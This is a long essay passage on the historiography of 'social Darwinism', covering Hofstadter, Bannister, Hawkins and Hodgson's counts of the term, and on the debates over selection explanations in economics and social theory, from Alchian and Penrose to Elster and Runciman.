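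Parsons's influence is easy to overstate. Turner and colleagues date the collapse of evolutionary analysis in sociology to the 1920s, and in 1932 the sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes was already calling the interests of the old biological sociologists "thorough anachronisms". Parsons supplied a rationale for abandoning such analysis and an accusatory name for it. In *Evolutionary Universals in Society* (1964), he himself called for a revival of evolutionary thinking.

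### Degler on motives and evidence

The historian Carl Degler described this separation in *In Search of Human Nature* (1991). He argued that the shift from biology to culture came mainly from a wish for a social order in which innate forces played no part in explaining how groups behave, and that the evidence followed later. He was not nostalgic for the old biology. According to the review in First Things, he thought that racist social Darwinism owed more to Darwin than to Spencer.

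Degler's case rests partly on how Boas and his students argued. By his account, Boas put the whole burden of proof on his opponents, so culture had to be the cause unless someone could conclusively prove a biological explanation. Kroeber's 1915 essay with the slogan about heredity fits this account. In it, he told historians to assume that all races were equal as carriers of civilisation, and admitted that nobody had proved or disproved this.

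Degler also describes how biologists forced reformers to choose between biology and culture. As long as people believed in Lamarckian inheritance, a reformer could hope that better schools and housing would improve children's heredity as well as their lives. August Weismann's experiments ended that hope, and in Degler's account only culture could still accumulate experience. He presents the choice as political, but a scientific result prompted it. If acquired traits do not pass to offspring, the rapid changes of recorded history cannot be mainly biological, and Kroeber could reach that conclusion without any political ideals.

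The obvious reply to Degler is that the evidence for racial hierarchy was bad. Spencer, in his skull measurements, and Pearson, in his remarks about Africa, assumed the hierarchy they were supposed to demonstrate. In 1923, a year before Congress imposed its quotas, the psychologist Carl Brigham used the American army's intelligence tests from the First World War to rank the peoples of Europe. In 1930 he withdrew the work and called it "without foundation". On the same tests, Black recruits from some northern states had outscored white recruits from some southern ones. Hereditarians answered that the ablest Black families had moved north. Otto Klineberg, a psychologist close to Boas, checked this in the early 1930s. He found from school records in several southern cities that the children who left had been about average pupils, and that Black children's test scores in New York tended to rise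 with the years they had lived there.

The dates give Degler some support, because they suggest that Boas and Kroeber were confident before they had the evidence to justify it. They took their stand during what Leonard calls the high-water mark of biological approaches to social problems, roughly 1890 to 1920, and Klineberg published in 1935, twenty years after Kroeber's slogan. But the hereditarians had no good evidence either, and since they were proposing to sterilise people and turn away ships, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on them. Boas and Kroeber's mistake was to go from "nobody has shown that heredity explains this" to "culture explains it", when nobody yet knew the explanation.

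Degler and his critics argue about heredity, above all about whether peoples differ in inborn ability. Veblen's theory of institutions does not depend on the answer. Even if Boas was entirely right about race, an old habit of thought could still have replaced its rivals because it suited the conditions of the time.

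## Whether there was a social Darwinist movement

When Talcott Parsons applied the term "social Darwinism" to every use of variation and selection in sociology, hardly anyone was using the phrase. Thirty years later, undergraduates were learning from American textbooks that social Darwinists had been a powerful force in the decades after the Civil War. Bannister traces this claim to Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) and to a few historians with similar views, such as Merle Curti and Eric Goldman. Bannister and other revisionist historians reply that critics largely invented the school of thinkers Hofstadter described.

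Sumner, Pearson and Galton used ideas of struggle, selection or heredity to defend markets, war or controls on breeding. Historians disagree about how many people argued this way, how much they owed to Darwin, and whether they had enough in common to be grouped under one name.

### Hofstadter's rise and fall of a doctrine

Hofstadter was still in his twenties in 1944, and the book grew out of his doctoral dissertation. Hodgson notes that Hofstadter had joined the American Communist Party in 1938, left it the next year over the Hitler–Stalin pact, and written in a 1939 letter, "I hate capitalism and everything that goes with it." The book sold 200,000 copies between 1955 and 1992.

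In his conclusion, Hofstadter asked why the individualists' reading of Darwin had prevailed in America until the 1890s, when Kropotkin's reading was just as logical. He answered that Americans recognised their own society in the picture of nature as a bloody struggle, so the country's dominant groups could present competition as good in itself. Then the middle class came to fear ruthless businessmen and monopolies, and critics easily demolished the doctrine. As this "Darwinian individualism" declined, a "Darwinian collectivism" of nations and races took hold. Writers had invoked the survival of the fittest mainly to support business competition at home, and now they invoked it to support expansion abroad. During the First World War Americans came to think of such talk as German, and by the end of the war, Hofstadter thought, social Darwinism had largely disappeared in America as a conscious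 philosophy.

The collectivist half of this story has better evidence. Roosevelt, Pearson and Bernhardi did talk about the fate of races and nations in the way Hofstadter described. The individualist half depends heavily on his claim that successful businessmen had accepted Darwinian terminology "almost by instinct", but Irvin Wyllie found very little of it in their writing.

Hofstadter ended with a list of conclusions that he said most humanists now accepted. The best known is that ideas like the survival of the fittest are useless for understanding society. He also said that social life has features that cannot be reduced to biology, that societies improve through technology and organisation rather than breeding, and that people should judge competition by its social consequences. Veblen, who used selection to explain institutions, could have agreed with all of these except the first. Hofstadter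 also remarked in passing that the survival of the fittest had "doubtful value in natural science". But between 1930 and 1942, biologists such as R. A. Fisher, Sewall Wright and Julian Huxley had already combined natural selection with genetics in a synthesis that has dominated biology ever since.

Hofstadter's own explanation of why the doctrine rose and fell resembles a selection explanation. He wrote that truth and logic matter less to the acceptance of a social idea than its "suitability to the intellectual needs and preconceptions of social interests". On this view, of the many ideas in circulation, the ones that last are those that suit the conditions of the time. He did not work out how this happens, but Veblen had said much the same about institutions and had called it natural selection.

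### How readers lost half of the book

Leonard explains the book's mixed influence by saying that it contains two Hofstadters. Hofstadter liked state planning and disliked biological explanations of society. The reformers of 1890 to 1920, whom he admired, often liked both. The first Hofstadter condemns biological arguments for laissez-faire, which was easy for him because he objected to both. The second records, somewhat reluctantly, that reformers used biology too, in support of eugenics, racism and empire.

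Hofstadter first says that men like Edward Ross, the sociologist who coined "race suicide", refused to regard the poor as unfit. Within four pages, he says that Ross found the eugenicists' biological data convincing.

Readers mostly remembered that Hofstadter applied the name "social Darwinism" to laissez-faire. Leonard found nineteen reviews of the book in JSTOR, a digital archive of academic journals, and all of them noted this use. By June 2007 the archive held 4,236 articles and reviews from 1944 onwards that used the name, and a third of these also mentioned Spencer or Sumner. Hofstadter's terms for the two kinds of Darwinism appeared in only fourteen, eight of which were reviews of his book.

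Without the distinction, people used the label for several bad things at once. In 1959 the sociologist George Simpson listed Spencer and Sumner as prominent social Darwinists and, a few pages later, called Hitlerism the most extreme variety of the doctrine. In 2007 *The New York Times* reported on its front page that Spencer had used evolution to justify colonialism and imperialism. A week later it printed a correction saying that he had opposed both, but it still called him a social Darwinist.

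### Hawkins's five beliefs

Anyone who wants to keep social Darwinism as a category has to explain what Spencer, who wanted a minimal state and hated war, has in common with Hitler. Mike Hawkins offers the most careful answer in *Defining Social Darwinism* (1997), the first chapter of his book on European and American thought. He divides every social theory into a world view and an ideology. A world view consists of assumptions about nature, humanity's place in it, and how both change over time. An ideology describes how people and institutions interact, criticises present arrangements and recommends others. Hawkins treats social Darwinism as a world view only, so people with opposite political programmes can share it.

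Hodgson quotes the five beliefs that make up this world view. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Biological laws govern all of organic nature, including humans.
2. Population growth puts pressure on resources, which produces a struggle for existence.
3. Physical and mental traits that give an advantage in this struggle, or in competition for mates, can spread through a population by inheritance.
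4. Over time, selection and inheritance produce new species and eliminate others.
5. These laws extend to many aspects of culture, perhaps all, and the first four beliefs can explain them.

Most biologists would accept the first four beliefs with some quibbles. Hodgson quibbles that biology has no laws comparable to Newton's, and that Darwin's struggle for existence also included the struggle against drought, cold and predators. The fifth belief distinguishes social Darwinists, but it is vague. It could mean that heredity determines nearly everything about a culture, or only that heredity sets some limits.

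Hodgson reads Hawkins as condemning any use of variation and selection in social science, but Hawkins's wording allows a narrower reading. The third belief concerns traits that people inherit, so a theorist who explains culture by the first four beliefs explains it by the heredity of its members. Ritchie and Veblen did not do this, so on this reading they are not social Darwinists. But Hawkins seems to apply his definition loosely, because he counts the philosophers William James and John Dewey as social Darwinists, although they mainly used Darwinian ideas in psychology and accepted only that biology has some influence on human nature.

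Hawkins counts James as a social Darwinist, but Hofstadter had opened his last chapter with James's attack on the worship of survival. A person can apparently be a social Darwinist in Hawkins's sense and still deny that survival shows merit. If so, classifying someone this way doesn't establish whether they thought the weak should be left to fail.

Hodgson also accuses Hawkins of exempting the left. Hawkins says that Kropotkin did not regard mutual aid as a result of natural selection, but Kropotkin wrote that natural selection "continually seeks out the ways precisely for avoiding competition". Hodgson is right about Kropotkin, who seems to meet the definition at least as well as James does. His suggestion that Marx and Engels might also qualify is less convincing. Engels described capitalism as the Darwinian struggle carried over from nature into society, but he meant this as a criticism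 of capitalism and said nothing about inherited advantages.

Hawkins's approach is still in use. The 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Charles Darwin’s The Origin of Species (1859)* likewise describes a "Social Darwinist worldview" and lists its central elements, beginning with evolutionary laws common to humans and nature.

### Bannister's stricter test

Robert Bannister's *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979) is the main revisionist work. In the preface to its 1988 edition, Bannister defines a social Darwinist as anyone who used phrases such as "natural selection" or "the struggle for existence", or otherwise invoked Darwin's authority, in discussing social policy of any kind, from socialism to militarism. This definition excludes economists who defend free competition because it keeps prices low, and racists who make no appeal to Darwin.

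Using this test, Bannister concluded that defenders of the free market rarely appealed to Darwin and were often wary of him, while socialists and reformers appealed to him openly and often. The reformers typically claimed to read Darwin correctly and said their opponents misread him. Bannister therefore thought it more useful to ask how people used the accusation of social Darwinism in arguments than who was guilty of it. A social Darwinist, he wrote, "was something nobody wanted to be", whereas Methodists and muckrakers adopted names that began as insults.

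The case of Oliver Wendell Holmes shows how the accusation of social Darwinism could depend on a man's reputation. In the 1870s, discussing the conviction of some striking gas workers in England, Holmes wrote that legislation must lead in the long run to the survival of the fittest. The passage was already in print when early admirers praised him as a liberal judge, but they did not mention any debt to Darwin. In 1943 the journalist Max Lerner defended him as a "gentlemanly" Darwinist. Later, hostile critics decided that Holmes had been a conservative and called him a social Darwinist outright.

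Bannister also thought the accusation had done harm. If people believe that a society left alone turns into a jungle, they may accept drastic controls to prevent it. His example is the journalist Ray Stannard Baker, who took signs of racial disorder as proof that the South needed segregation laws, although his notebooks recorded evidence that the laws were causing the clashes.

A colleague told Bannister that he had defined the issue "so that no one counts". Bannister answered that the definition came from the accusers, who had charged their opponents with misusing Darwin in particular. Hofstadter, who read an early draft of the argument, wrote to Bannister that reading sources with such "a fineness of distinction" might be logically justified, but that intellectual history "proceeds by more gross distinctions than you are aware of". This is reasonable, since a shopkeeper who had read neither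 Spencer nor Darwin could still have picked up the notion that the poor were nature's failures, but a historian who claims this happened needs some evidence of what shopkeepers thought.

British scholars instead widened the definition. Robert Young argued that Darwin's science was so full of the language of political economy that no one could separate the two. In *Social Darwinism and English Thought* (1980), Greta Jones extended the term to theories that reduce society to the exercise of individual abilities and look for a natural basis for the social order. According to Bannister, she counts Talcott Parsons as a social Darwinist, although he had tried to ban the whole approach.

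Who counts as a social Darwinist therefore depends a good deal on the test:

| Test | Who passes | Who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bannister: appeals to Darwin or his phrases in arguing about policy | Carnegie, Kropotkin, many socialists | Economists who defend competition because it lowers prices |
| Hawkins: holds the five beliefs | Spencer, Sumner, William James, Hitler | Marx, Engels |
| O'Connell and Ruse: must also believe that humans descend from other primates | Spencer, Sumner, Carnegie | Hitler |
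| Parsons: applies variation and selection to society | Ritchie, Veblen, Keller | Believers in fixed stages, such as Morgan |

### Who first called whom a social Darwinist

In a 1984 article, the historian Donald Bellomy traced the phrase "social Darwinism" to continental Europe and observed that writers had always reserved it for ideas they disagreed with. He added that "historians have not always disliked the same things."

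The earliest use of "social Darwinism" that Leonard and Hodgson have found is from 1877, when Joseph Fisher accused the legal historian Henry Maine of it in an article on landholding in Ireland. Hodgson cannot tell what Fisher meant by the term. The anarchist Émile Gautier was much clearer in a pamphlet published in Paris in 1880. He argued, as Kropotkin later would, that applying Darwin correctly to society meant cooperation. Giuseppe Vadalà-Papale helped to popularise the term in Italy with an 1882 book, and the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde was one of the few academics to use it approvingly.

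The term "social Darwinism" reached American journals through reviews of foreign books. In 1895 the Harvard economist Frank Taussig praised the Italian socialist Achille Loria for demolishing what Taussig called "current misapplications of the theory of natural selection to social phenomena", as Hodgson reports from his earlier search. In 1903 Ross, who had published his theory of race suicide two years earlier, wrote of the "master error of the social Darwinists", who thought that economic struggles had to resemble biological ones. Jacques Novicow's attack on the doctrine, published in French in 1910, mainly concerned war and racial conflict. Novicow counted Lester Ward among the social Darwinists because Ward believed that conflict between races drives progress. Ward denied that he was a social Darwinist but continued to believe that racial conflict drives progress.

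None of these writers used the label for Spencer or Sumner. Leonard thought Hofstadter was the first to call Sumner a social Darwinist, in a 1941 article, but Hodgson's 2002 search of academic journals turned up an earlier case. The American sociologist Bernhard Stern had applied the label to Sumner in 1933, which is the earliest known instance. In 1937 the economist Leo Rogin quoted, with apparent approval, a Soviet sociologist who regarded Spencer as influenced by social Darwinism. Hofstadter then grouped Spencer and Sumner together in 1941 and gave each a chapter in his 1944 book.

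Hodgson attributes this change to politics. Mass unemployment had turned many intellectuals against capitalism, and Stern, Rogin and Hofstadter all had Soviet sympathies at some point. Stern helped found the Marxist journal *Science and Society*, where in 1941 he complained of a "plethora of baneful apologetics of capitalism" based on natural selection, though he did not name any. In a footnote, Hodgson raises the possibility that the Soviet authorities partly directed the campaign through American sympathisers, but says there is no clear evidence that they did.

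Without such evidence, the suggestion should carry no weight, and Stern's politics do not show that he was wrong about Sumner. Sumner had told readers of the *Princeton Review* that people did not make the law of the survival of the fittest and could not repeal it. In his 2006 essay *Social Darwinism: An American Perennial*, Bannister suggests that attacks on Sumner provoked him to answer in kind. Around 1878, for example, a labour activist had published verses, dedicated to Sumner, in which a tramp robs a political economist while quoting Spencer and Darwin at him. Even if Bannister is right, Sumner still made the claim in print.

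Hodgson also overstates how new the laissez-faire meaning was in the 1930s. Gautier had used the phrase "social Darwinism" against defenders of capitalist competition in 1880. As Leonard points out, Ward called it "wholly inappropriate to characterize as social Darwinism the laissez faire doctrine" in 1907, presumably because somebody was doing so. Stern and Hofstadter added the names of Spencer and Sumner to this existing meaning.

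### Counting the phrase

Hodgson has searched JSTOR twice for the term "social Darwinism". In 2002 he searched only English-language journals and found 32 items up to 1939. When he repeated the search in July 2023, the archive was several times larger, and he could include French, German and Italian. He searched for "social Darwinism", "social Darwinist" and "social Darwinian", and compared the results with all articles and reviews that contained "human", "social" or a word beginning with "societ" or "econom".

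Hodgson found 126 articles or reviews that used the term up to 1939. Only 37% were in English, about 47 items over more than sixty years, and many of these were reviews of French or Italian books. The 126 made up 0.016% of the comparison group, or roughly one item in 6,000. Nearly all the writers criticised whatever they called social Darwinism, and D. Collin Wells's 1907 paper on eugenics was the only explicit defence Hodgson had found in his first search. In other languages, use peaked at 23 items in the first decade of the twentieth century and then declined. From 1940 to 1942 he found just 17 items in all languages, four of them in *Science and Society*.

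Use of the term rose steeply after 1944. Leonard, who searched the archive in 2007, counted 49 items between 1916 and 1943 and 4,258 from 1944 onwards. These totals exaggerate the change, because academics published far more after the war and the second period is more than twice as long. As a share of everything Leonard searched, the term went from about 0.02% to about 0.17%, a seven- or eightfold increase. The press adopted it later. Bannister found four uses in *The New York Times* before 1940 and 75 in the 1980s, when the Democrats' 1984 platform offered voters a choice "between social decency and social Darwinism".

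Hodgson has an interest in the outcome, because he advocates generalized Darwinism and believes that fear of the label has held it back. If social Darwinism was mostly a myth, one objection to his work is much weaker. However, anyone with access to the archive can repeat his counts, so they do not depend on his motives. He restated his case for a wider audience in *Social Darwinism: the myth and its reinvention* (2025).

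The counts are good evidence of how the label was used, but they cannot show that the ideas were absent. Pearson's lecture on the struggle of race with race would appear in Hodgson's results only if Pearson or a reviewer had used the phrase. Hodgson conceded in 2004 that the ideas may have existed even if the label was wrong.

To defend his method, Hodgson cites Helena Rosenblatt's history of the word "liberal". Rosenblatt found that the people who first called themselves liberals cared about duties as well as rights and often accepted state intervention, unlike the "classical liberals" whom later free-market writers described. The comparison is imperfect because liberals used the word for themselves, while almost nobody called himself a social Darwinist. A search for "social Darwinist" therefore mostly finds people criticizing someone else.

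Academic journals are also a poor place to look for popular opinion. Bannister wrote in 1988 that Darwinian analogies were a minor part of social thought, and that he had read thousands of pages without finding any. By 2006 he could search old magazines and newspapers electronically, and this time he looked for Darwinian phrases rather than the label "social Darwinism". He found thousands of passages from 1870 to 1900 that applied "natural selection", "struggle for existence" or "survival of the fittest" to human affairs. In a note he withdrew his earlier view that such language was rare.

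Bannister kept his main conclusion because most of the passages were rhetorical flourishes. Writers applied "survival of the fittest" to opera scenery, yoga and the head-dresses of Spanish women, and in 1878 a Buffalo doctor advertised his family medicine as an example of it. Bannister still found no body of writers who used Darwin to defend ruthless business. But his retraction is a reason for caution about his earlier method, since one scholar's reading, however diligent, had missed thousands of examples.

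Hodgson objects that historians like Hawkins draw up a list of traits, look for people who have them, and inevitably find some. A historian with another list would find other people. This is a serious problem for claims about how common or influential social Darwinism was, because a collection of examples does not show how many writers on the same subjects lacked the traits. Definitions can still be useful. Doctors also decide what counts as a case of a disease before they look for patients, and their results are informative if they apply the definition consistently and examine healthy people too. Because Hawkins stated his criteria openly, Hodgson could point out that Kropotkin meets them.

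### What is left of each account

The evidence favors the revisionists' view that there was no social Darwinist movement for laissez-faire. Eugenics, by comparison, was a movement by any ordinary standard. Its supporters called themselves eugenicists, founded the Eugenics Education Society in London in 1907, published journals and held an international congress in 1912. No one has found anything similar among people who used Darwin's ideas to defend free markets. Bowler (2009), a historian of evolutionary biology who is not involved in the dispute over Hofstadter's politics, also thinks that popular images of "a rampant social Darwinism" distort our view of the period.

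The standard account holds up better where Hofstadter wrote about races and nations. Bannister allows an exception here for a handful of Americans who happily expected Black people to die out by natural selection. Bowler found a few Europeans who wrote in a similar way, including an Oxford geologist who thought natural selection would punish races that failed to develop their strengths. Bannister adds that such predictions usually introduced a demand for segregation or other state action. Even so, the people who made them applied selection to human beings and drew political conclusions, as Hofstadter said the collectivists did.

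Studies of continental Europe have found few social Darwinist defenders of laissez-faire. Bannister reports that Linda Clark found a few French economists who compared market competition to the struggle for existence, but that they tended to soften the comparison. Alfred Kelly found that social Darwinism was a fairly minor strain in German thought, and he excluded most of the militarists before 1920 from it, even Bernhardi. That seems too strict, since Bernhardi called war a biological necessity.

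Bannister's magazine search also gives Hofstadter some unintended support. In 1890 the trade journal *Manufacturer and Builder* wrote that mechanics keep what is good and reject what is worthless, and called this the survival of the fittest. Bannister says that few if any of these writers equated survival with moral superiority, and he may be right. But the journal and the Buffalo doctor did treat survival as a sign of quality. A customer could accept that inference about a medicine without belonging to any school of thought or having an opinion about the poor.

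## Scientific objections to selection explanations, and the replies

Hofstadter thought the idea of the survival of the fittest was useless for understanding society, and also dangerous. If it was useless, social scientists had a good reason to drop selection explanations, regardless of how people had used them in politics. Economics is a good place to test his claim of uselessness. Six years after Hofstadter's book, the American economist Armen Alchian revived the idea to solve a technical problem unrelated to heredity or race.

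### Alchian on profit without foresight

Economics textbooks assumed that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. In 1939, as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008), Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further and argued that "maximise your profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain, because each plan then has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. One plan might earn more on average but could ruin the firm, while another earns less and is safer. An owner can prefer one, but he cannot know which will prove more profitable.

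Alchian proposed that the market selects among firms. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, however their owners reached their decisions. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the highest possible profit.

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, even if the travellers don't know. If someone moves the fuel to another road, cars stranded there will start again, and the traffic pattern will change without anyone changing route.

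Selection can produce changes that a survey of managers would miss. Suppose two workshops each sell $950 of the same goods a day. One employs ten workers and spends $200 a day on machinery, and the other employs five workers and spends $500. At a daily wage of $50, their costs are $700 and $750, so both make money. If the wage rises to $80, their costs become $1,000 and $900, so the workshop with more workers loses money and eventually closes. Both owners could truthfully say that they never adjust their workforce to wages, yet the average number of workers per workshop would fall from 7.5 to 5.

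Alchian also allowed for luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, if their heirs continued the game. One player in each of these pairs would have been ahead the whole time without any skill. So a company's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of good management unless we know how many companies started and what risks they took. Carnegie ignored this problem when he inferred from the fortunes earned by managerial talent that such talent must be rare.

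Alchian thought that real firms, rather than acting at random, copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup. Sometimes they copy imperfectly and so innovate. He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. But he warned that the market can select only from what firms have tried, so the survivors may be far from the best possible. Trial and error may not lead an individual firm to the best possible result either. He compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

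### Penrose on decisions

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked Alchian's argument and two biological analogies by Kenneth Boulding in 1952. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, explains that she distinguished analogies that merely enliven a description from those meant to explain something. An explanatory analogy requires some reason to believe that the two processes have enough in common. Penrose thought that firms and organisms did not, because people run firms on purpose. She argued that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, whereas it makes sense as somebody's attempt to do something.

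She also argued that firms may try to change their environment to suit themselves. This is a serious problem for the Chicago example, which takes the locations of the filling stations as given. If a rich traveller can pay for a station on his own road, an economist who explains the traffic by the location of the fuel has not explained why the fuel is there. A company that lobbies for a tariff is likewise trying to change the conditions it operates in.

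Penrose also objected on political grounds that leaving the growth of firms to laws of nature "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives" and makes that growth look inevitable. She cited Hofstadter in a footnote. She granted that Alchian had avoided Spencer's crudities and tried to avoid his value judgements, but thought the same basic objections applied. Levallois connects this with her experience of McCarthyism, though he admits he has no direct evidence that her circumstances dictated her view. The political charge is a weak criticism of Alchian's article, because he wanted to predict the effects of taxes and higher wages and did not say that governments should leave firms alone.

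Alchian replied in 1953 that his references to biology were "merely expository" and that the theory did not need them. Penrose answered by quoting his own statement that his approach embodied the principles of biological evolution and natural selection. She was right about what he had written, but the theory does not need the biology, since the example of the two workshops works without any mention of organisms.

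Her criticism of the missing decisions is harder to dismiss, and her later theory supplies some of what Alchian left out. Langlois (2024) explains in *Edith Penrose* that she thought firms grow when managers notice profitable uses for resources they already have. Managers learn their skills in a particular firm, so firms inevitably differ in what they do well. During the Second World War the Hercules Powder Company, which she studied from the inside, developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant it could no longer get. The company was sure the gum had other uses but did not know which, so it advertised in the trade press and challenged customers to find some. Soon a wide variety of companies were buying it.

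Deliberate decisions explain why Hercules made the gum and placed the advertisement, but not which uses caught on, because nobody at Hercules had thought of those uses. Penrose's theory is mainly about what firms try and Alchian's is mainly about what survives, so an economist could accept both. Penrose grew friendlier to evolutionary economics and told Hodgson late in life that she had revised her opinion.

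### The missing feedback

In Alchian's theory the link between a practice and its survival is clear, because firms that lose money cannot pay their bills. Other social scientists often explained institutions by their benefits without describing any such link. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked this habit in the late 1970s and early 1980s, especially among Marxists. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he set out five conditions that must hold if an institution's function for a group is to explain the institution. In simpler words:

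1. The institution has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who keep the institution going do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or does not realise that the institution produces it.
5. The effect keeps the institution going, by a chain of causes that runs through the group.

If people maintain an institution because they want its effects, their purposes explain it, and a functional explanation adds nothing. Elster complained that most writers showed that an institution had a benefit but did not establish the feedback that the fifth condition requires. Selection among firms is one way to supply that feedback, and it can do so even when the second condition is not met, as in the example of the polluting firms.

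Elster added that people, unlike natural selection, can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. They can leave a local optimum, the rock in Alchian's analogy, because they foresee a better one. Researchers therefore have to weigh a selection explanation against the simpler hypothesis that somebody planned the outcome.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens objected to the idea that societies have needs. In Giddens's view, the claim that capitalism needs unemployed workers to keep wages down at best describes what would happen if everyone had a job, and does not explain why some people lack one. He did accept explanations by causal loops. For example, poor families may get bad schooling, which leads to badly paid work, which keeps the next generation poor. Such a loop can last for decades without meeting a need of society or benefiting the people in it.

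In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), Giddens extended his criticism to evolutionary theories. He argued that "adaptation" is too vague to explain much when applied to a whole society, and that people learn about their own history and use that knowledge to change its course. Much of this counts more against stage theories than against selection among firms or customs. But it gives a reason to doubt that any selection pressure will stay constant for long, since people who notice it may act to remove it.

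The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose 1978 defence of Marx was one of Elster's targets, replied that we can know that an effect explains something before we know how. A naturalist who had never heard of natural selection could reasonably conclude that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. If a feature keeps appearing where it would be useful and not elsewhere, the pattern is evidence that its usefulness explains it. Elster answered that some third factor might produce both the feature and the conditions in which it is useful. Cohen has a point, but his method requires many cases, including places where the feature would have been useless, and most functional explanations concern a single society.

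An experiment on Indian textile firms, published by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2013, provides an example of evidence for feedback. The researchers gave one group of plants near Mumbai five months of help with management practices such as tracking stock, recording defects and maintaining machines. The comparison plants got only a month of diagnosis. The practices made production cheaper and better. Productivity in the first group rose by about 17% in a year, and within three years the firms that had received the help had opened more plants. Because the researchers chose the plants at random, better locations or more talented owners are unlikely to explain these results.

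Even so, selection had not made these practices common in the industry. Bloom and colleagues thought that most owners had not known about them or had doubted their value, and that badly run firms faced too little competition to be driven out. An experiment can show that a practice helps firms grow, but whether this explains how common the practice is depends on how strong the advantage has been and how long it has lasted.

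Schools may make children punctual and obedient, and employers may well benefit. But to claim that schools drill children in these habits because employers need them, one must also show how the benefit keeps the drill in place. Employers might lobby for strict schools, or towns with disciplined workers might become richer and spend more on such schools. Or teachers might just want a quiet classroom, in which case the drill would continue even if no employer gained from it. A historian could check whether strict schools gained money or pupils after factories opened nearby. Without such evidence, the feedback from employers' benefit to schools is only an assumption.

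### What evolves when culture evolves

Ideas and customs are much harder to count than factories. In their 1999 paper "Does Culture Evolve?", the historian Joseph Fracchia and the biologist Lewontin, who had stated the general conditions for selection in 1970, doubted that culture evolves in any sense that would help historians. According to *The Value of W*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, they questioned whether an idea such as "the idea of monotheism" can be a cultural unit. A medieval rabbi and a Methodist preacher both believe in one God, but mean rather different things by it. If we count these as one idea, it has been spreading for thousands of years, but if we count them as two or twenty, some have spread and others have vanished. We need a reason for choosing one count before we can say which variant won.

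The disagreement goes beyond monotheism. *Cultural Evolution* reports that after about a hundred years of discussion there are few signs of consensus on what it is that evolves. An investigator can still use a selection explanation for one problem by defining its variants, such as two ways of keeping accounts, but the lack of consensus makes a single theory of all culture much harder to build.

Fracchia and Lewontin also thought that models in which people pick up cultural traits one after another neglect power. People grow up inside a culture, and rulers can impose parts of it on them. If a king makes his subjects change their religion, they convert more because of his army than because the religion appeals to them. A selectionist can count the army among the conditions that determine which religion spreads, but then most of the explanation lies in how the king got the army and why he used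 it to impose that religion.

Several other common objections have fairly short answers. People often design new practices for a purpose, which leaves less for selection to explain, but selection still matters when their designs fail for reasons they did not foresee. The explanation is circular if a practice's success is the only measure of its fitness, so an investigator has to identify independently what gave it a better chance of spreading. People also rarely copy an idea exactly, but this is a problem only if the idea changes so much that no difference between variants lasts long enough to matter.

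The British sociologist W. G. Runciman was one of the most persistent defenders of selection in social theory. In *Socialising Darwin*, Runciman (1998) describes how the journal *Sociology* rejected one of his papers on selection, then accepted a carefully unpolemical one. In *Culture does evolve*, his 2005 reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, he argued that Darwinian theory lets scholars combine general principles with the history of particular cases, in the study of cultures as well as species. A biologist can use the principle of selection to make sense of the history of one island's finches, even though nobody can deduce those finches from the principle.

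Runciman had tried this himself in a 2004 case study of Christianity's spread in the third century. The case is useful because Christianity had been growing for more than two centuries before any emperor favoured it. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated in 1996 that growth of 40% a decade would have turned 1,000 Christians in the year 40 into about six million by 300. That rate is high but requires no mass conversions. Stark suggested that Christianity grew because Christians nursed one another through epidemics, had more surviving children since they opposed infanticide, and converted their friends and relatives.

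The growth rate does not show which of these causes mattered most. Christianity may have spread mainly because better nursing helped its members survive, or mainly because outsiders converted, perhaps for reasons to do with Roman family life or the weakness of the older cults. Both are selection explanations in the broad sense, but they would lead a historian to look for different evidence. Fracchia and Lewontin could fairly say that the historian would have had to ask these questions even without the idea of selection.

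### The general framework

Kenta Tsuda was sceptical of the programme of writers like Runciman, but in a 2011 essay in New Left Review he defended them against the common charge that any use of selection is biology. Hilary and Steven Rose had called Runciman and Hodgson evolutionary psychologists, and Christopher Prendergast had suggested that the literary historian Franco Moretti came close to social Darwinism. Tsuda replied that these authors study cultural things that vary and spread through processes separate from the natural selection of organisms.

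He thought the programme should instead be judged by its concepts and by what it could explain about religion, literature, economic change and society in general. This is a demanding test because, by his account, the programme's supporters hope for a rigorous science that applies to every part of social life. Bankruptcy removes firms, while detective stories disappear when readers get bored with them. We can call both selection, but knowing a lot about bankruptcy will not help anyone predict which detective stories will last.

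The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the best answer to this problem in 1965. He proposed that social scientists use a general model of variation and selective retention, of which biological evolution is only one example. He listed several ways social selection can work: whole societies survive or collapse, groups borrow from one another, and people imitate certain individuals, promote them to positions of influence, or make deliberate choices. These processes can conflict, as when people imitate a habit that weakens their group, so anyone who explains a custom by selection has to say which process was at work.

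Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen developed a similar view in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). They argue that Darwinian principles are necessary to explain how populations of firms or institutions change, but never sufficient, because each case also needs its own causal explanation. Unlike Veblen and Keller, they distinguish replicators, such as habits and routines, from interactors, such as the competing firms that carry them.

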